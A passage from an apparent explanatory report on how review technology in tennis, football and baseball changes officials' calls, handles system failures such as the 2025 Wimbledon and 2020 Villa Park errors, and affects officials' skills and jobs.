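| Landed in, but officials called them out | 40% | 36% |

After allowing for the match situation and the speed of the ball, the first rate rose by an estimated 8.6 percentage points and the second fell by 4.1. The fall could easily be chance, since one that large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if review had no effect. The evidence for the rise is stronger but still borderline, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 16.3 points. The shift is clearer when the analysis includes balls that landed 20 to 40 mm inside the line, where wrong "out" calls fell by 7.7 points.

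Officials seem to have leaned towards calling "out" before review was introduced, and the two error rates were nearly equal afterwards. Whitney's group had also reported this bias, but Mather had not found it.

Officials didn't clearly become more accurate overall. Their error rate within 100 mm fell by an estimated 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. Earlier versions of the study gave the same estimate and described it as an 8% fall in mistakes, so Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that umpires had improved. The estimate has barely changed since then, but Almog and colleagues now say the main finding is the change in the type of error.

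After review was introduced, officials' error rate on serves that landed within 20 mm of a line rose by 7.3 points, or about 23%. On other shots, the error rate within 100 mm fell by 2.3 points, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. Officials may already have been watching serves as closely as they could, because they know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. Before review, they got 11.6% of close calls wrong on the slowest quarter of serves and 15.6% on the fastest quarter of other shots, even though the serves were faster. If so, extra concentration would help only during rallies, while a greater reluctance to call "out" would affect both serves and other shots.

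### Why officials might prefer to call a ball in

A wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call because it stops the rally. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and one of the players will often be angry about the decision.

In earlier versions of the study, the researchers estimated that officials cared 37% more about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could expose them. Their model assumed that officials weigh the effort of paying attention against the discomfort of being overruled. Under this estimate, an official who had previously minded wrong "in" and "out" calls equally would need to be about 58% sure a ball was out before calling it, up from 50%. The estimate depends on the model, and the data can't separate embarrassment from a reasonable wish to keep rallies going.

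The shift toward calling more balls in suggests that officials minded the consequences of some reversals more than others. In the matches with review, players got 34% of wrong "in" calls within 100 mm corrected, but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. On those figures, officials who only wanted fewer reversals should have called more balls out. (The true shares may be higher, because the study counts 489 corrections, while the 38% success rate that Abramitzky and colleagues found would imply more than 700.)

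The researchers also examined how officials' calls changed later in the same match after Hawk-Eye overturned one. They used upheld calls of the same kind as the comparison, because those challenges also put officials under scrutiny but didn't show them to be wrong. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, the shift towards calling close balls in was 11.5 percentage points larger than after it upheld one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a thousand. After it overturned an "in" call, officials shifted 6.7 points towards "out", though the evidence for this is weaker.

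This is good evidence that officials react to being overruled, because it compares calls within a match rather than across years. But it doesn't fully explain why they leaned towards "in" overall. Players got 297 wrong "in" calls and 192 wrong "out" calls reversed, so the larger number of overturned "in" calls would roughly offset the officials' stronger reaction to each overturned "out" call. The overall shift probably also reflects what officials expected to happen if they wrongly called a ball out.

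### Other explanations for the change

Tournaments were not randomly assigned to have review. Six of the seven tournaments without it took place in 2005 and the other in 2006, so anything else that changed in those years could have affected the results. A leading official told the researchers that the pool of umpires, their training and the line judges' positions stayed much the same. At first, Hawk-Eye's results didn't count towards umpires' assessments, so career worries are unlikely to explain the change in their calls.

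When the researchers compared only events they could observe both with and without review, the overall shift between the two kinds of error shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points. A shift of that size would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The direction stayed the same whichever event they left out, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few tournaments.

The measured effect may understate the real one, because television commentators already had Hawk-Eye's results before players were allowed to challenge calls, so officials' mistakes could already be exposed in the earlier matches. The shift also seems to have taken more than a year to develop. Officials may have gradually got used to the new rules, but some other slow change in the sport could also explain it.

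### Is the exchange of errors worthwhile?

Almog and colleagues show that officials do not go on making the same mistakes once a review system can overrule them. A tournament deciding whether to buy such a system can therefore misjudge its value by counting how many of the officials' current mistakes it would correct.

They compare that simple forecast with what happened, using the same correction rates in both cases:

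| Wrong calls left, per 100 balls within 100 mm | No review | Review, if officials had called as before | Review, as officials actually called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Wrong "out" | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

The simple forecast was that review would reduce errors by 3.68 per hundred close calls. The actual reduction was 4.86, so review was about 32% more valuable than forecast if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and correcting them has no downside.

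After officials changed how they made calls, 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls remained than forecast, but 0.39 more wrong "in" calls remained. The decrease is about four times the increase, so if a remaining wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a remaining wrong "out" call, review is worth less than forecast, even though fewer mistakes remain overall.

The researchers apply this to the decision to buy Hawk-Eye, using a charge of $50,000 to run it on one court for a week, or $80 for each of the week's 625 close calls. If a wrong "in" and a wrong "out" are equally harmful, the system pays for itself under the simple forecast when each error costs at least $2,174, but allowing for officials' behaviour lowers that threshold to $1,645. If a wrong "in" is instead ten times as harmful, a tournament that puts the harm at $4,000 for a wrong "in" and $400 for a wrong "out" would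 buy the system based on the simple forecast. It would lose money, because after allowing for officials' behaviour, the system pays for itself only if a wrong "out" costs at least $435.

Correcting an error can also cause harm, such as an argument over replaying the point. If that does as much harm as the wrong call did, reversing the call gains nothing. Review could then be worth using only if it led officials to make fewer mistakes.

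The 32% figure is less certain than the argument behind it. Most of the extra value comes from the fall in officials' errors, from 13.9 to 12.5 per hundred close calls, and that fall may not be real. If one mistake in every hundred close calls had changed from a wrong "out" to a wrong "in", and the total had stayed the same, review would be worth only about 3% more than the forecast. In tennis there is no obvious reason to think a wrong "in" is four times as bad as a wrong "out", so the officials' shift probably did little harm and may have helped. Players also gained far more from the corrections themselves. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that "final decisions are way better" with review.

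### The late flag in football

In football, IFAB lets assistant referees deliberately delay an offside flag during the most promising attacks, a practice similar to the one tennis officials seem to have drifted into. Raising the flag usually stops the attack, and if the flag was wrong, no review can give the attackers their chance back. If the assistant waits and the attacker scores, the VAR can check the position and cancel the goal.

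Delaying an offside call protects valid goals, but players keep sprinting and tackling in play that may not count, and someone can get hurt. The audio alerts that FIFA used at the 2026 World Cup should reduce the need to wait when a player is clearly offside, but not when the position is close.

An assistant referee who delays a flag still makes a decision, but a referee who suspects a foul and waves play on is relying on the VAR to make it. The VAR intervenes only if the referee's decision is clearly wrong. Suppose the referee thinks a penalty is 60% likely to be right but lets play continue to be safe, and the VAR thinks it is 70% likely to be right but doesn't consider the referee's mistake obvious. The attackers get no penalty, although both officials thought they probably deserved one. IFAB tries to prevent this by requiring referees to decide as if there were no VAR.

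Viktor Gyokeres's handball in November 2026 partly fits this pattern, since the referee suspected an offence but left the VAR to decide whether he should look. One incident can't show that referees often behave this way.

The Premier League's totals don't suggest that referees are leaving more decisions to the VAR. If they were, the VAR should have more to overturn, but overturned decisions fell between 2022/23 and 2025/26. This is weak evidence, because VARs may also have become more reluctant to intervene. The totals also start three years after the league adopted VAR, so they don't show whether referees changed their habits when it was introduced.

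VAR may have made officiating less favourable to home teams. Lee and colleagues cite three studies in which home bias fell after VAR arrived but did not disappear. The fall could come from the VAR's corrections, fairer first decisions by referees, or both.

### Baseball's shrinking strike zone

Baseball offers far more data, because every called pitch requires a judgement about a boundary. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches called by 141 major-league umpires between 2015 and August 2026. They measured changes in the location of the called strike zone's edge, where an umpire is equally likely to say ball or strike, separately from changes in its sharpness. An umpire who sees pitches better will switch from balls to strikes over a shorter distance, while one who has only become more reluctant to call strikes will have an equally blurred edge closer to the middle of the plate.

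To compare seasons fairly, the researchers measured every pitch against the 2026 automated zone. Before 2026, the league's data gave each pitch's location at the front of the plate, so they used its speed and acceleration to calculate its location at the middle. They selected about 842,000 pitches that passed within three inches of one edge and well away from the corners. They then projected the 2015 to 2025 trend to 2026 and compared the projection with what happened that year.

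In 2026 the bottom and both sides of the called strike zone moved inwards by more than the trend predicted, while the top stayed within its expected range. The edges had been getting sharper for years before anyone could challenge a pitch, and their sharpness in 2026 stayed close to that trend. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here’s How* also found a smaller zone using another method, dividing the area around the plate into a fine grid and tracing the line where umpires call half of pitches strikes.

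Some of the pitch types in the study by Lee and colleagues show what this did to the two kinds of error:

| Pitches near the edge | Outside the zone but called strikes: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone but called balls: 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

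Wrong strikes fell sharply for all six pitch types in the study, and by more than the earlier trend predicted. Wrong balls rose noticeably only for changeups. Umpires had been calling a larger zone than the automated one, so shrinking theirs brought the two closer together and added few wrong balls. If they kept shrinking it, they would eventually add more wrong balls than they removed wrong strikes.

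Umpires moved toward the automated zone unevenly because they still adjusted their zone to the count. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, studied more than a million pitches from 2009 to 2011 and found that with two strikes, the chance of a called strike in the corners fell by as much as 19 percentage points. In 2026 the inward shift made umpires more accurate at 3–0, where the called zone had been largest, but it could make the already small zone at 0–2 even smaller.

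Umpires became more even-handed between players. Before 2026, they tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helped those batters. The difference in zone size narrowed in the first season of challenges.

### Was it the challenges or the new zone?

Major League Baseball introduced challenges and a new definition of the strike zone for all umpires on the same day. Umpires who followed the new definition would have called a smaller zone even if they had no fear of challenges. Lee and colleagues adjust for differences between the old and new definitions, but no group of umpires worked under only one of the changes.

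The league was already pushing umpires toward a tighter strike zone before 2026. FanGraphs links that earlier tightening to a new grading system, with umpires getting more balls right but missing more strikes. The zone tightened more in 2026 than the earlier eleven-season trend would predict, but that trend may not fully reflect the recent change in grading.

The pattern of challenges gives another reason to doubt that fear of being overruled explains the smaller zone. Catchers and pitchers challenged wrong balls more often than batters challenged wrong strikes. Suppose, roughly in line with the 2026 data, that batters challenge 25% of wrong strikes, that catchers and pitchers challenge 45% of wrong balls, and that every one of those challenges succeeds. An umpire who cared only about avoiding reversals should then call a strike whenever the chance that the pitch was one exceeds

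0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.45) = 36%.

Such an umpire would call a larger zone, not a smaller one. Fear of challenges could still have made umpires study the new zone more carefully, but the direction of the change fits the new definition and the league's grading better. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, also examines uneven challenge pressure in strike calls, and Almog and colleagues cite it.

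Umpires' responses to individual reversals are easier to connect to the challenges. As in the tennis study, Lee and colleagues compared overturned calls with calls upheld on challenge. When the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game. When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to get smaller, though this could have been chance. The adjustment appeared only at the edge of the zone where the umpire had made the mistake, so an umpire corrected on a low pitch didn't start calling high pitches differently.

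By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could no longer detect either adjustment. They looked only at pitches before the first reversal of the new game, to avoid mixing old feedback with new. They could have missed a small lasting effect, but umpires don't seem to learn the zone permanently from one correction. Umpires also receive few corrections, because the machine overturns only two or three calls in an average game and each umpire works behind the plate in only some games.

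The short-lived adjustment also means that players can be treated slightly differently depending on earlier challenges. A pitch just below the knees may be called a ball in the third inning and a strike in the fifth because a catcher won a challenge in between. If the umpire had been calling the zone too small, the second call is more accurate, but the first pitch still counts as a ball.

### Monitoring before challenges

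Baseball monitored umpires with cameras long before players could challenge their calls. One early system, QuesTec, measured pitches so that the league could evaluate umpires after the game. According to Lee and colleagues, Bradbury found some evidence in a 2019 study that QuesTec reduced shirking, but emphasised that umpires were also responding to instructions the league had already given them. The effects of monitoring and instructions were therefore hard to separate well before 2026.

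Scrutiny may matter most where officials have biases they don't recognise. *Strike Three*, a study of racial bias among major-league umpires, found that pitchers gave up fewer runs when they shared the home plate umpire's race or ethnicity, and it linked the bias to situations with little scrutiny. Evaluating umpires after the game can discourage such a bias across thousands of pitches, including those no player would think of challenging, but it can't change the result of the game in which the umpire made the mistake.

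### Losing the skill

When a machine makes every call, the official no longer practises that judgement. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied how this affected baseball umpires, using more than 62,000 major- and minor-league games from 2017 to 2023. Umpires moved between minor leagues that had automated ball and strike calls and ones that had not, so Cho could compare umpires who had never used the machine with those who had used it and then gone back to calling pitches themselves.

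Umpires' calls were 6.4 percentage points more accurate while they had the machine's help, but this is little evidence of their own ability, since the machine was supplying the calls. When they lost its help, their accuracy fell to 2.0 points below where it had started, roughly the gap between an average umpire and one in the bottom 5%. On harder-to-judge pitches, the loss was 3.7 points.

Umpires slowly regained accuracy after a full season with the machine. In their first game without it, they were 3.6 points less accurate than before. The loss shrank to 1.7 points by the middle of the season and was still about 1.0 at the end.

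Even short periods of automation may have made umpires less accurate. In 2023, Triple-A umpires alternated between full automation and challenges. After one automated game, their accuracy was 0.3 points lower, barely distinguishable from no change. It was 1.2 points lower after two in a row and 1.0 points lower after three.

Cho used the Covid-19 pandemic to test whether lack of practice could explain the decline. Minor-league umpires had no season in 2020, while major-league umpires had a shortened one. In their first month back, the minor-league umpires' accuracy had fallen by only 0.8 points relative to the major-league umpires'. Working with the machine therefore seems to have reduced accuracy more than not working at all. The comparison isn't exact, because the 3.6-point loss among umpires who had used the machine comes from a single first game, while the 0.8-point loss comes from a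 whole month, during which umpires could recover. But the 0.8-point loss was still smaller than the 1.7-point loss that remained among umpires who had used the machine halfway through the following season. One possible reason is that umpires who expect a machine to make the calls have less incentive to keep up their skills.

Some of the loss may instead come from umpires applying a different strike zone. The automated zones of those years differed from the one umpires were used to, so an umpire who had announced the machine's calls for a season might keep using its zone after leaving. The umpire's measured accuracy would then fall even if they saw every pitch as well as before.

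Calls at first base are harder to explain that way, because they involve no strike zone. When umpires who had worked with the machine were stationed there, teams requested about 0.1 more replay reviews per game, an increase of 44%. The whole increase came from calls that replay officials overturned. These umpires seem to have become worse at judging whether a runner had beaten the ball, even though no machine had made those calls for them. The effect is small, though, at about one extra reversal every ten games.

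High-skilled umpires became 4.7 points less accurate without the machine, while less skilled ones became 0.9 points less accurate, a drop that could have been chance. Part of the difference between the groups may also be luck, since umpires who score best in one period usually score a little lower in the next. But it would make sense for more skilled umpires to lose more when they stop using their skills.

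Major-league umpires still call every pitch, so they should still get the practice that full automation takes away. The sharpness of their strike zone continued on its earlier trend in 2026, with no sign that they had begun to lose their skill.

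## What happens when the technology fails?

When a machine breaks down, officials may have to make the calls they normally leave to it. Breakdowns are rare, so the officials are out of practice, and they may not know that the machine has failed.

### Three points on Centre Court

At Wimbledon on July 6, 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Sonay Kartal at 4–4 in the first set. She was a point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand beyond the baseline. Television replays showed that the ball was out, but the Hawk-Eye electronic line calling (ELC) system didn't call it, and Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. According to Sridhar (2025), in *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests*, an automated voice then said "STOP STOP" and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, phoned the organisers for advice. He had the players replay the point because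 the system had not tracked the ball.

Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replayed point and lost the game soon afterwards. "You took the game away from me," she told Helwerth. She still won the match 7–6, 6–4, according to the Associated Press's *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* (2025).

The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, found that an operator had mistakenly switched the system off on part of the server's side of the court. Staff normally shut it down between matches. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said it had been off for three points (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). Helwerth had made the calls himself on the first two. The review official, who monitors the system from a booth, and a Hawk-Eye official should both have told him it was down, but neither did.

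This kind of failure is hard for an umpire to notice because automatic line calling announces only balls that are out. Silence normally means that the ball was in, but when the tracking is not running, the system is also silent when a ball is out.

### Why Pavlyuchenkova didn't get the point

Under the men's tour rulebook (ATP, 2024), the chair umpire makes the call if the system doesn't, and the players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Wimbledon has its own procedures, but Bolton described much the same choice. She said Helwerth could have ruled on the shot himself and that she assumed he "had not seen it properly".

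Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had thought the ball was out. She suspected that he "was scared to take such a big decision". Pat Cash, a former Wimbledon champion commentating for the BBC, said the ball had landed "right in front of [Helwerth's] face", according to Front Office Sports. Taylor Fritz, who hadn't seen the point, asked what the umpire was there for if he wasn't going to call the ball.

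Helwerth may have thought the ball was out without being sure enough to say so. Under the ITF's *Grand Slam Rulebook 2026* (2026), chair umpires may overrule a line umpire only if they are certain beyond reasonable doubt. To change a "good" call, they must have seen a gap between the ball and the line. Helwerth had no line umpire to overrule, so these limits didn't strictly apply. But an umpire used to overruling immediately or not at all, and never in response to a protest, could easily feel it was too late to call the ball out after a phone call and a complaint.

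Bolton's verdict on Helwerth is unclear. Sridhar quotes her as saying that he "acted entirely correctly", but Fendrich reports that she included him among the people at fault. Replaying the point was the right decision if Helwerth really couldn't tell whether the ball was out, but if he thought it clearly was, he should have given Pavlyuchenkova the point.

The umpire couldn't use the television pictures to decide, because Wimbledon had dropped player challenges that year and had no other video procedure. The old challenge system, which some fans wanted back, would have helped because a line judge would already have made a call. A Hawk-Eye review would have been useless, since Hawk-Eye hadn't tracked the ball, but under the ATP's challenge rules, the line judge's call stands if the review fails, and the player doesn't lose a challenge.

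Ordinary video would also have settled the matter. Under the ATP's 2024 video review rules, if a player properly challenges a line call and the tracking system can't produce a result, the umpire can check the video for clear evidence. Wimbledon added video review in 2026, but it excludes line calls.

Replaying a point puts the player who should have won it at a disadvantage, even though it sounds neutral. If a server wins 60% of points and is one point from the game, and losing the replay would return the score to 40–40, from which a player must get two points ahead to win, the server would win the game about 88% of the time. A correct call would have given the server the game, so the replay reduces the chance of winning it by 12 percentage points. That is reasonable if nobody knows where the ball landed, but here anyone watching television knew.

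### The same problem a year earlier

The ATP had already faced a similar problem in Montreal in August 2024. Frances Tiafoe was serving at 4–5, 30–30 when Alejandro Tabilo hit a return long and the system missed it. Open Court (2024), a tennis news site, reports that the umpire learned over his walkie-talkie that the ball had been out but still had the point replayed. Tiafoe double-faulted and went on to lose the set.

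A week later in Cincinnati, Brandon Nakashima hit a ball out against Fritz, but the rally continued until the system called "stop, stop". The screens showed that the ball had been well out. The umpire, Greg Allensworth, ordered the point replayed because Fritz hadn't stopped in time. Fritz thought this was absurd, since automatic calls are meant to free players from having to stop and question them.

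Both umpires were following the rulebook, which let them correct a missed call only on the last shot of a point or when a player stopped. *ATP issues "common sense" rule change after electronic line-calling controversy* reports that the tour changed the rule within days. If the review official finds during a rally that an earlier ball was out, that finding now stands.

This rule would have given Tiafoe and Fritz their points, because the system had information about the ball, even though that information reached the umpire late. It wouldn't have helped Pavlyuchenkova, because the system had no information about Kartal's shot.

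### What Wimbledon changed

The day after Pavlyuchenkova's match, the club removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking. "This error cannot now be repeated," it said in a statement quoted by Channels TV's *Wimbledon Changes Line-Calling System After Embarrassing Blunder* (2025). The change probably did prevent that error from happening again, but it did not address other kinds.

A different failure occurred the next day, in Fritz's quarter-final against Karen Khachanov. During a rally, the system called "fault", a call that applies only to serves. According to theScore's *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal*, Fritz had begun his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court by the net, so the system did not recognise the start of the point. It then treated one of his later shots as the serve. The umpire had the players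 replay the point, which Khachanov won, though Fritz won the match.

A replay was easier to defend this time, because the false call had interrupted a rally that either player could still have won.

The LTA had described this weakness in its January 2024 guidance for officials. An operator has to start the tracking and select the correct service box before every serve, and a quick underarm serve can catch the operator unprepared. Automatic line calling therefore depends on people doing these tasks correctly hundreds of times a match.

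In June 2026 the system failed across the Wimbledon qualifying tournament at Roehampton. Putney.news' *Lights out at Roehampton* reports that a power cut stopped play for almost 90 minutes in temperatures above 34°C. Lulu Sun's match against Oceane Dodin stopped on set point, according to tennis.kiwi's *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying* (2026). Herman reported for Reuters that the system had also disrupted play two days earlier.

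This was a worse breakdown than the one on Centre Court, but it was fairer to the players because everyone knew the system was down and nobody lost a point because of it. They had a long wait, since there were no line judges to take over. Under the ATP's rules, play similarly stops for up to 15 minutes, and a supervisor then decides when and how to resume.

Feng Li, a professor of information management, blamed institutions more than equipment for the Centre Court failure. In an article republished by Armstrong (2025), Li argued that Wimbledon had no formal challenge or human override, so players had no immediate remedy when the system failed. Wimbledon did lack a challenge, but Li seems to be wrong about the override, since Helwerth had already called two balls that the system missed. He lacked a warning that the system was off and a way to check the third ball.

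### A silent watch at Villa Park

Goal-line technology works similarly to line calling. The referee's watch and earpiece signal only when the whole ball has crossed the line. On June 17, 2020, in the Premier League's first match after its pandemic break, Aston Villa goalkeeper Orjan Nyland caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own line. The Premier League (2020) said that referee Michael Oliver didn't award a goal because he got no alert. Oliver pointed to his watch to explain this to the players. The match finished 0–0.

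Hawk-Eye, which ran the system, apologised "unreservedly". It said that the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras, which had never happened to that extent in more than 9,000 matches. According to its statement, reproduced in NBC Sports' *Statement on Aston Villa v Sheffield United Goal Decision System error*, the system had passed its test before kick-off. Such a test can show that the cameras are working, but not that their view of the ball will be clear during play.

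The VAR could have corrected the mistake, since the television footage showed the ball over the line. The refereeing body acknowledged that the VAR could check such incidents, but said he hadn't intervened because the officials on the field had received no signal and the situation was unique. The VAR was supposed to be a second safeguard, but he relied on the same system as the referee.

It is tempting to say that Oliver should have trusted his eyes. But a referee has good reason to believe a watch that has hardly ever been wrong. Suppose a referee is 95% sure from what they saw that the ball crossed the line, and that the system misses one real goal in a thousand. Of every 100,000 such incidents, 95,000 would be goals, and the watch would stay silent for 95 of them. It would also stay silent for the 5,000 that weren't goals. When the watch is silent, the chance that the ball went in is therefore

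95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) = about 2%.

If the referee knows that the cameras can't see the ball, the watch's silence is no longer evidence, and the chance goes back to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show that telling officials when the system has lost the ball would help more than urging them to be braver. The VAR was in a better position than the referee, because clear footage of the ball behind the line should outweigh even a very reliable watch.

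The result stood, and the missing goal may have decided which club was relegated to the second division. Villa finished the season one point above Bournemouth, who went down. If Villa had lost 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, the two clubs would have been level on points and Bournemouth would have survived on goal difference. Villa might, however, have scored in the rest of the match. *Sport and technology* (Powell, Vale and Barnard, 2020) discusses the legal claims that such failures might lead to.

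### Blaming a machine that worked

The machine worked properly in the Korean game of April 2024, but the plate umpire announced a strike as a ball. The Samsung Lions were batting against the NC Dinos with two out. By the machine's count, the last of the three pitches thrown before NC's manager objected was strike three, which should have ended the inning. Instead the batter walked, and Samsung went on to win.

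A live microphone picked up the umpires' discussion of the objection. The crew chief told the plate umpire to say that he had heard "ball" in his earpiece, because that was their only way out. The crew chief then told the crowd that the audio call had been "ball", that the system had recorded a strike, and that NC had objected too late.

The league dismissed the crew chief. It suspended the plate umpire and the third-base umpire, both of whom received the machine's calls, for three months without pay. It also told the staff operating the system to step in if the umpires seemed confused about a call.

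The umpires probably chose this excuse because it was plausible. Systems do fail, and spectators could not hear the earpiece. The umpires could not defend the mistake by saying the pitch was close, because they only had to repeat the call they heard. The league has since let the teams hear the audio too, which makes the lie much harder to tell and lets teams object before the next pitch. A sport that lets officials set aside a machine's ruling because of a malfunction needs a record that someone else can check.

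### What stands when the machine can't decide

The simplest fallback is a call that a human has already made. Challenge systems and VAR have one built in, but full automation doesn't:

| Arrangement | Has a human already made a call? | What stands if the machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, challenges (ATP rules) | Yes | The original call, and the player keeps the challenge |
| Tennis, ELC (ATP rules) | No | The chair umpire's call, or a replayed point if the umpire can't tell |
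| Football, VAR | Yes | The referee's decision |
| Major League Baseball | Yes | The umpire's call, and the team keeps the challenge |
| Korean baseball | No | The plate umpire's own call |

IFAB says it makes referees decide first partly because a lost connection to the video room could otherwise leave the match with no decision. Goal-line technology shows how this can happen. Oliver formally had the final say on whether Sheffield United had scored, but he treated the lack of a signal from his watch as the answer.

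IFAB also has rules for when the people who run VAR can't continue. Only someone qualified for the role may replace a VAR or replay operator. If nobody qualified is available, the match goes on without VAR. If the only assistant VAR drops out, the teams can, in exceptional circumstances, agree in writing to continue with just the VAR and the operator.

Playing on without VAR would have changed nothing in most Premier League matches in 2025/26. On average, one decision was overturned after a VAR review every 3.6 matches, so if those decisions were spread at random, roughly three matches in four had none.

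In football, a match is generally still valid after a VAR malfunction, a wrong decision involving the VAR, or a review that the rules didn't allow. Under the protocol, the same applies to goal-line technology. Tennis reaches a similar result by making the on-court officials' findings of fact binding, so Pavlyuchenkova couldn't appeal to the tournament referee about where the ball had landed. These rules are hard on the team or player harmed by an error, but without them a club could try to have a match replayed months later over one missed signal.

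Sports also have to decide who reports a failure. At Grand Slam tournaments, the review official must tell the chair umpire and the referee immediately, and tell them again once someone has tested the repaired system. Officials' duties published by the ITF (2025) also cover a screen that contradicts itself, for example by showing the ball out next to the word "IN". The review official then asks the operator for the measured distance, which decides the call. But these procedures start only when somebody notices the problem, and on Centre Court nobody did for three points. A light beside the umpire's chair that stayed on only while the system was tracking would be more dependable.

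Even after a warning, a chair umpire can't fully replace the machine. The umpire has to watch every line from beside the net. Line judges each watched their own line and still often misjudged balls that landed within a few centimetres of it. An umpire can catch a ball that lands well out, as Kartal's did, but will get many close calls wrong. In 2025 Wimbledon had former line judges on court as match assistants, but their job was to support the umpire, and Bolton saw no need for them to call lines again.

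Several umpires also told Open Court they had lost the habit of being ready to overrule, much as baseball umpires became less accurate after working with automated calls. Allensworth admitted to Fritz that he had thought Nakashima's ball was out, but he hadn't stopped the point. But umpires can still step in when the mistake is obvious. At Delray Beach in 2021, the system called a ball out in a doubles match, which uses a wider court than singles. The umpire, Fergus Murphy, overruled it and radioed the operators to make sure they had set it to doubles.

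## What happened to the officials' jobs and standing?

Automatic line calling has replaced most line judges in top-level tennis, while video review in football created a new officiating job. Baseball umpires still call every pitch, but spectators now see a machine overturn some of their calls.

### From line judge to match assistant

Wimbledon used to have about 300 line judges. When it switched to electronic line calling in 2025, it kept around 80 of them as match assistants, a new role, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wimbledon's human touch yields to electronic eyes* (2025). The tournament's undated summary, *Officials cover more than 760 matches during The Championships*, lists 64 match assistants, 40 chair umpires and 36 review officials, who monitor the technology.

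Patricia Baillie-Lane, a line judge for ten years, describes the new job in Wimbledon's *Meet the match assistants* (2025). Two assistants sit behind the chair umpire. They open cans of balls, help with ball changes, measure the net and escort players to the toilet. She finds the work less stressful than calling lines because she no longer has to concentrate on the moment the ball lands.

Reports differ on whether match assistants also back up the machine. Cyprus Mail says they would step in if the system failed, but Feng Li, in the article republished by Armstrong, says they had no role in making rulings. The Centre Court failure in 2025 supports Li, since the chair umpire made the calls alone while the tracking was off. Even as a backup, two assistants could watch only some of the lines that a team of up to nine used to cover.

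Few people made a living as line judges. BBC Sport's *Why 'best-dressed officials' are missing from Wimbledon* reports that the best now earn up to £200 a day plus expenses, so working all 14 days of Wimbledon at that rate would earn them £2,800. Pauline Eyre used her annual leave to call lines there for 16 years, and officials like her mainly lost a fortnight they loved rather than an income.

Line judges still work at the French Open, many women's tour events and lower-level tournaments. The Association of British Tennis Officials told Reuters that its line umpires were getting fewer days' work, and that the match assistant role had made up for only part of the loss. BBC Sport's *Wimbledon brings in electronic line calling for 2025* notes that video review has also created many new roles, though these need far fewer people per court.

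### The route to the umpire's chair

Chair umpires have traditionally started out as line judges. Eyre worries that the quality of umpiring will suffer, because people have less reason to call lines at a local under-12s event if they can't hope to reach Wimbledon.

Malgorzata Grzyb, who chairs the officials' association, replied that new British officials now train as both line and chair umpires from the start, so they can reach the chair sooner. She pointed out that countries without a Grand Slam tournament have produced world-class chair umpires in a similar way. This is a good answer about training, but it doesn't address Eyre's point about motivation. Match assistants still have to train as line umpires first, so some people will learn to call lines to qualify for a job that doesn't involve it. It will probably take years to find out who is right, because today's leading umpires rose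 through the old system.

Even with automatic line calls, the chair umpire still rules on whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player, enforces the time limits, deals with bad behaviour and makes the call when the tracking fails. John McEnroe, the former champion famous for shouting at umpires, has suggested doing without them. Thomas Sweeney, who umpired the 2023 French Open women's final, told BBC Sport that matches need a person who can absorb pressure and show players some understanding. He also said the job "can feel a bit lonely" with nine fewer people on court.

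### Training for the video room

A VAR needs to know the laws of football as well as a referee does, but the work is quite different. Refsplaining's *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, written by someone involved in the Premier League's training, divides it into seven parts.

The hardest term to define is "clear and obvious error". In VAR's early days, English officials tried letting a decision stand if 20% of them thought it was correct. They have since slightly raised the threshold for intervening, because people in the game wanted fewer interventions. Trainees practise this judgement every week in simulations and discussions.

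They also learn to identify where an attack began, since an attacker's foul before that point can't normally cancel a goal. A Premier League match has between 15 and 50 cameras, and the VAR has to choose the right pictures quickly with help from a replay operator, who in England works for Hawk-Eye. Slow motion is particularly difficult because it can make a mild tackle look brutal, and it may already have affected the VAR's judgement by the time they realise this.

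Instructors train VARs on foreign matches because trainees would remember what happened in Premier League ones, and they turn the sound off. Match pressure is much harder to reproduce. Instructors have tried having trainees discuss decisions in front of all the Premier League's referees, which raises their pulse a little, but some experienced VARs still struggle in real matches.

*Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) examines how referees in Israel's top league adapted to VAR. Eleven of the league's 17 referees took part. Each completed 45 hours of VAR instruction, and the association introduced the system in six months instead of the recommended twelve. During that time the referees had hardly any of their normal training. They received some pay for the sessions, though some didn't think it was enough, and the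 association told them that VAR would bring extra officiating work.

The same officials worked as referees and video assistant referees (VARs), sometimes on consecutive days, and complained that they had no time to recover. One solution is to specialise, as Mike Dean did in England when he became a full-time VAR in 2022 after he stopped refereeing on the pitch.

### Correcting a colleague

Refsplaining notes that a VAR who says too much when sending the referee to the monitor may seem to be leading the referee to an answer, while one who says too little risks letting the referee miss what the pictures show.

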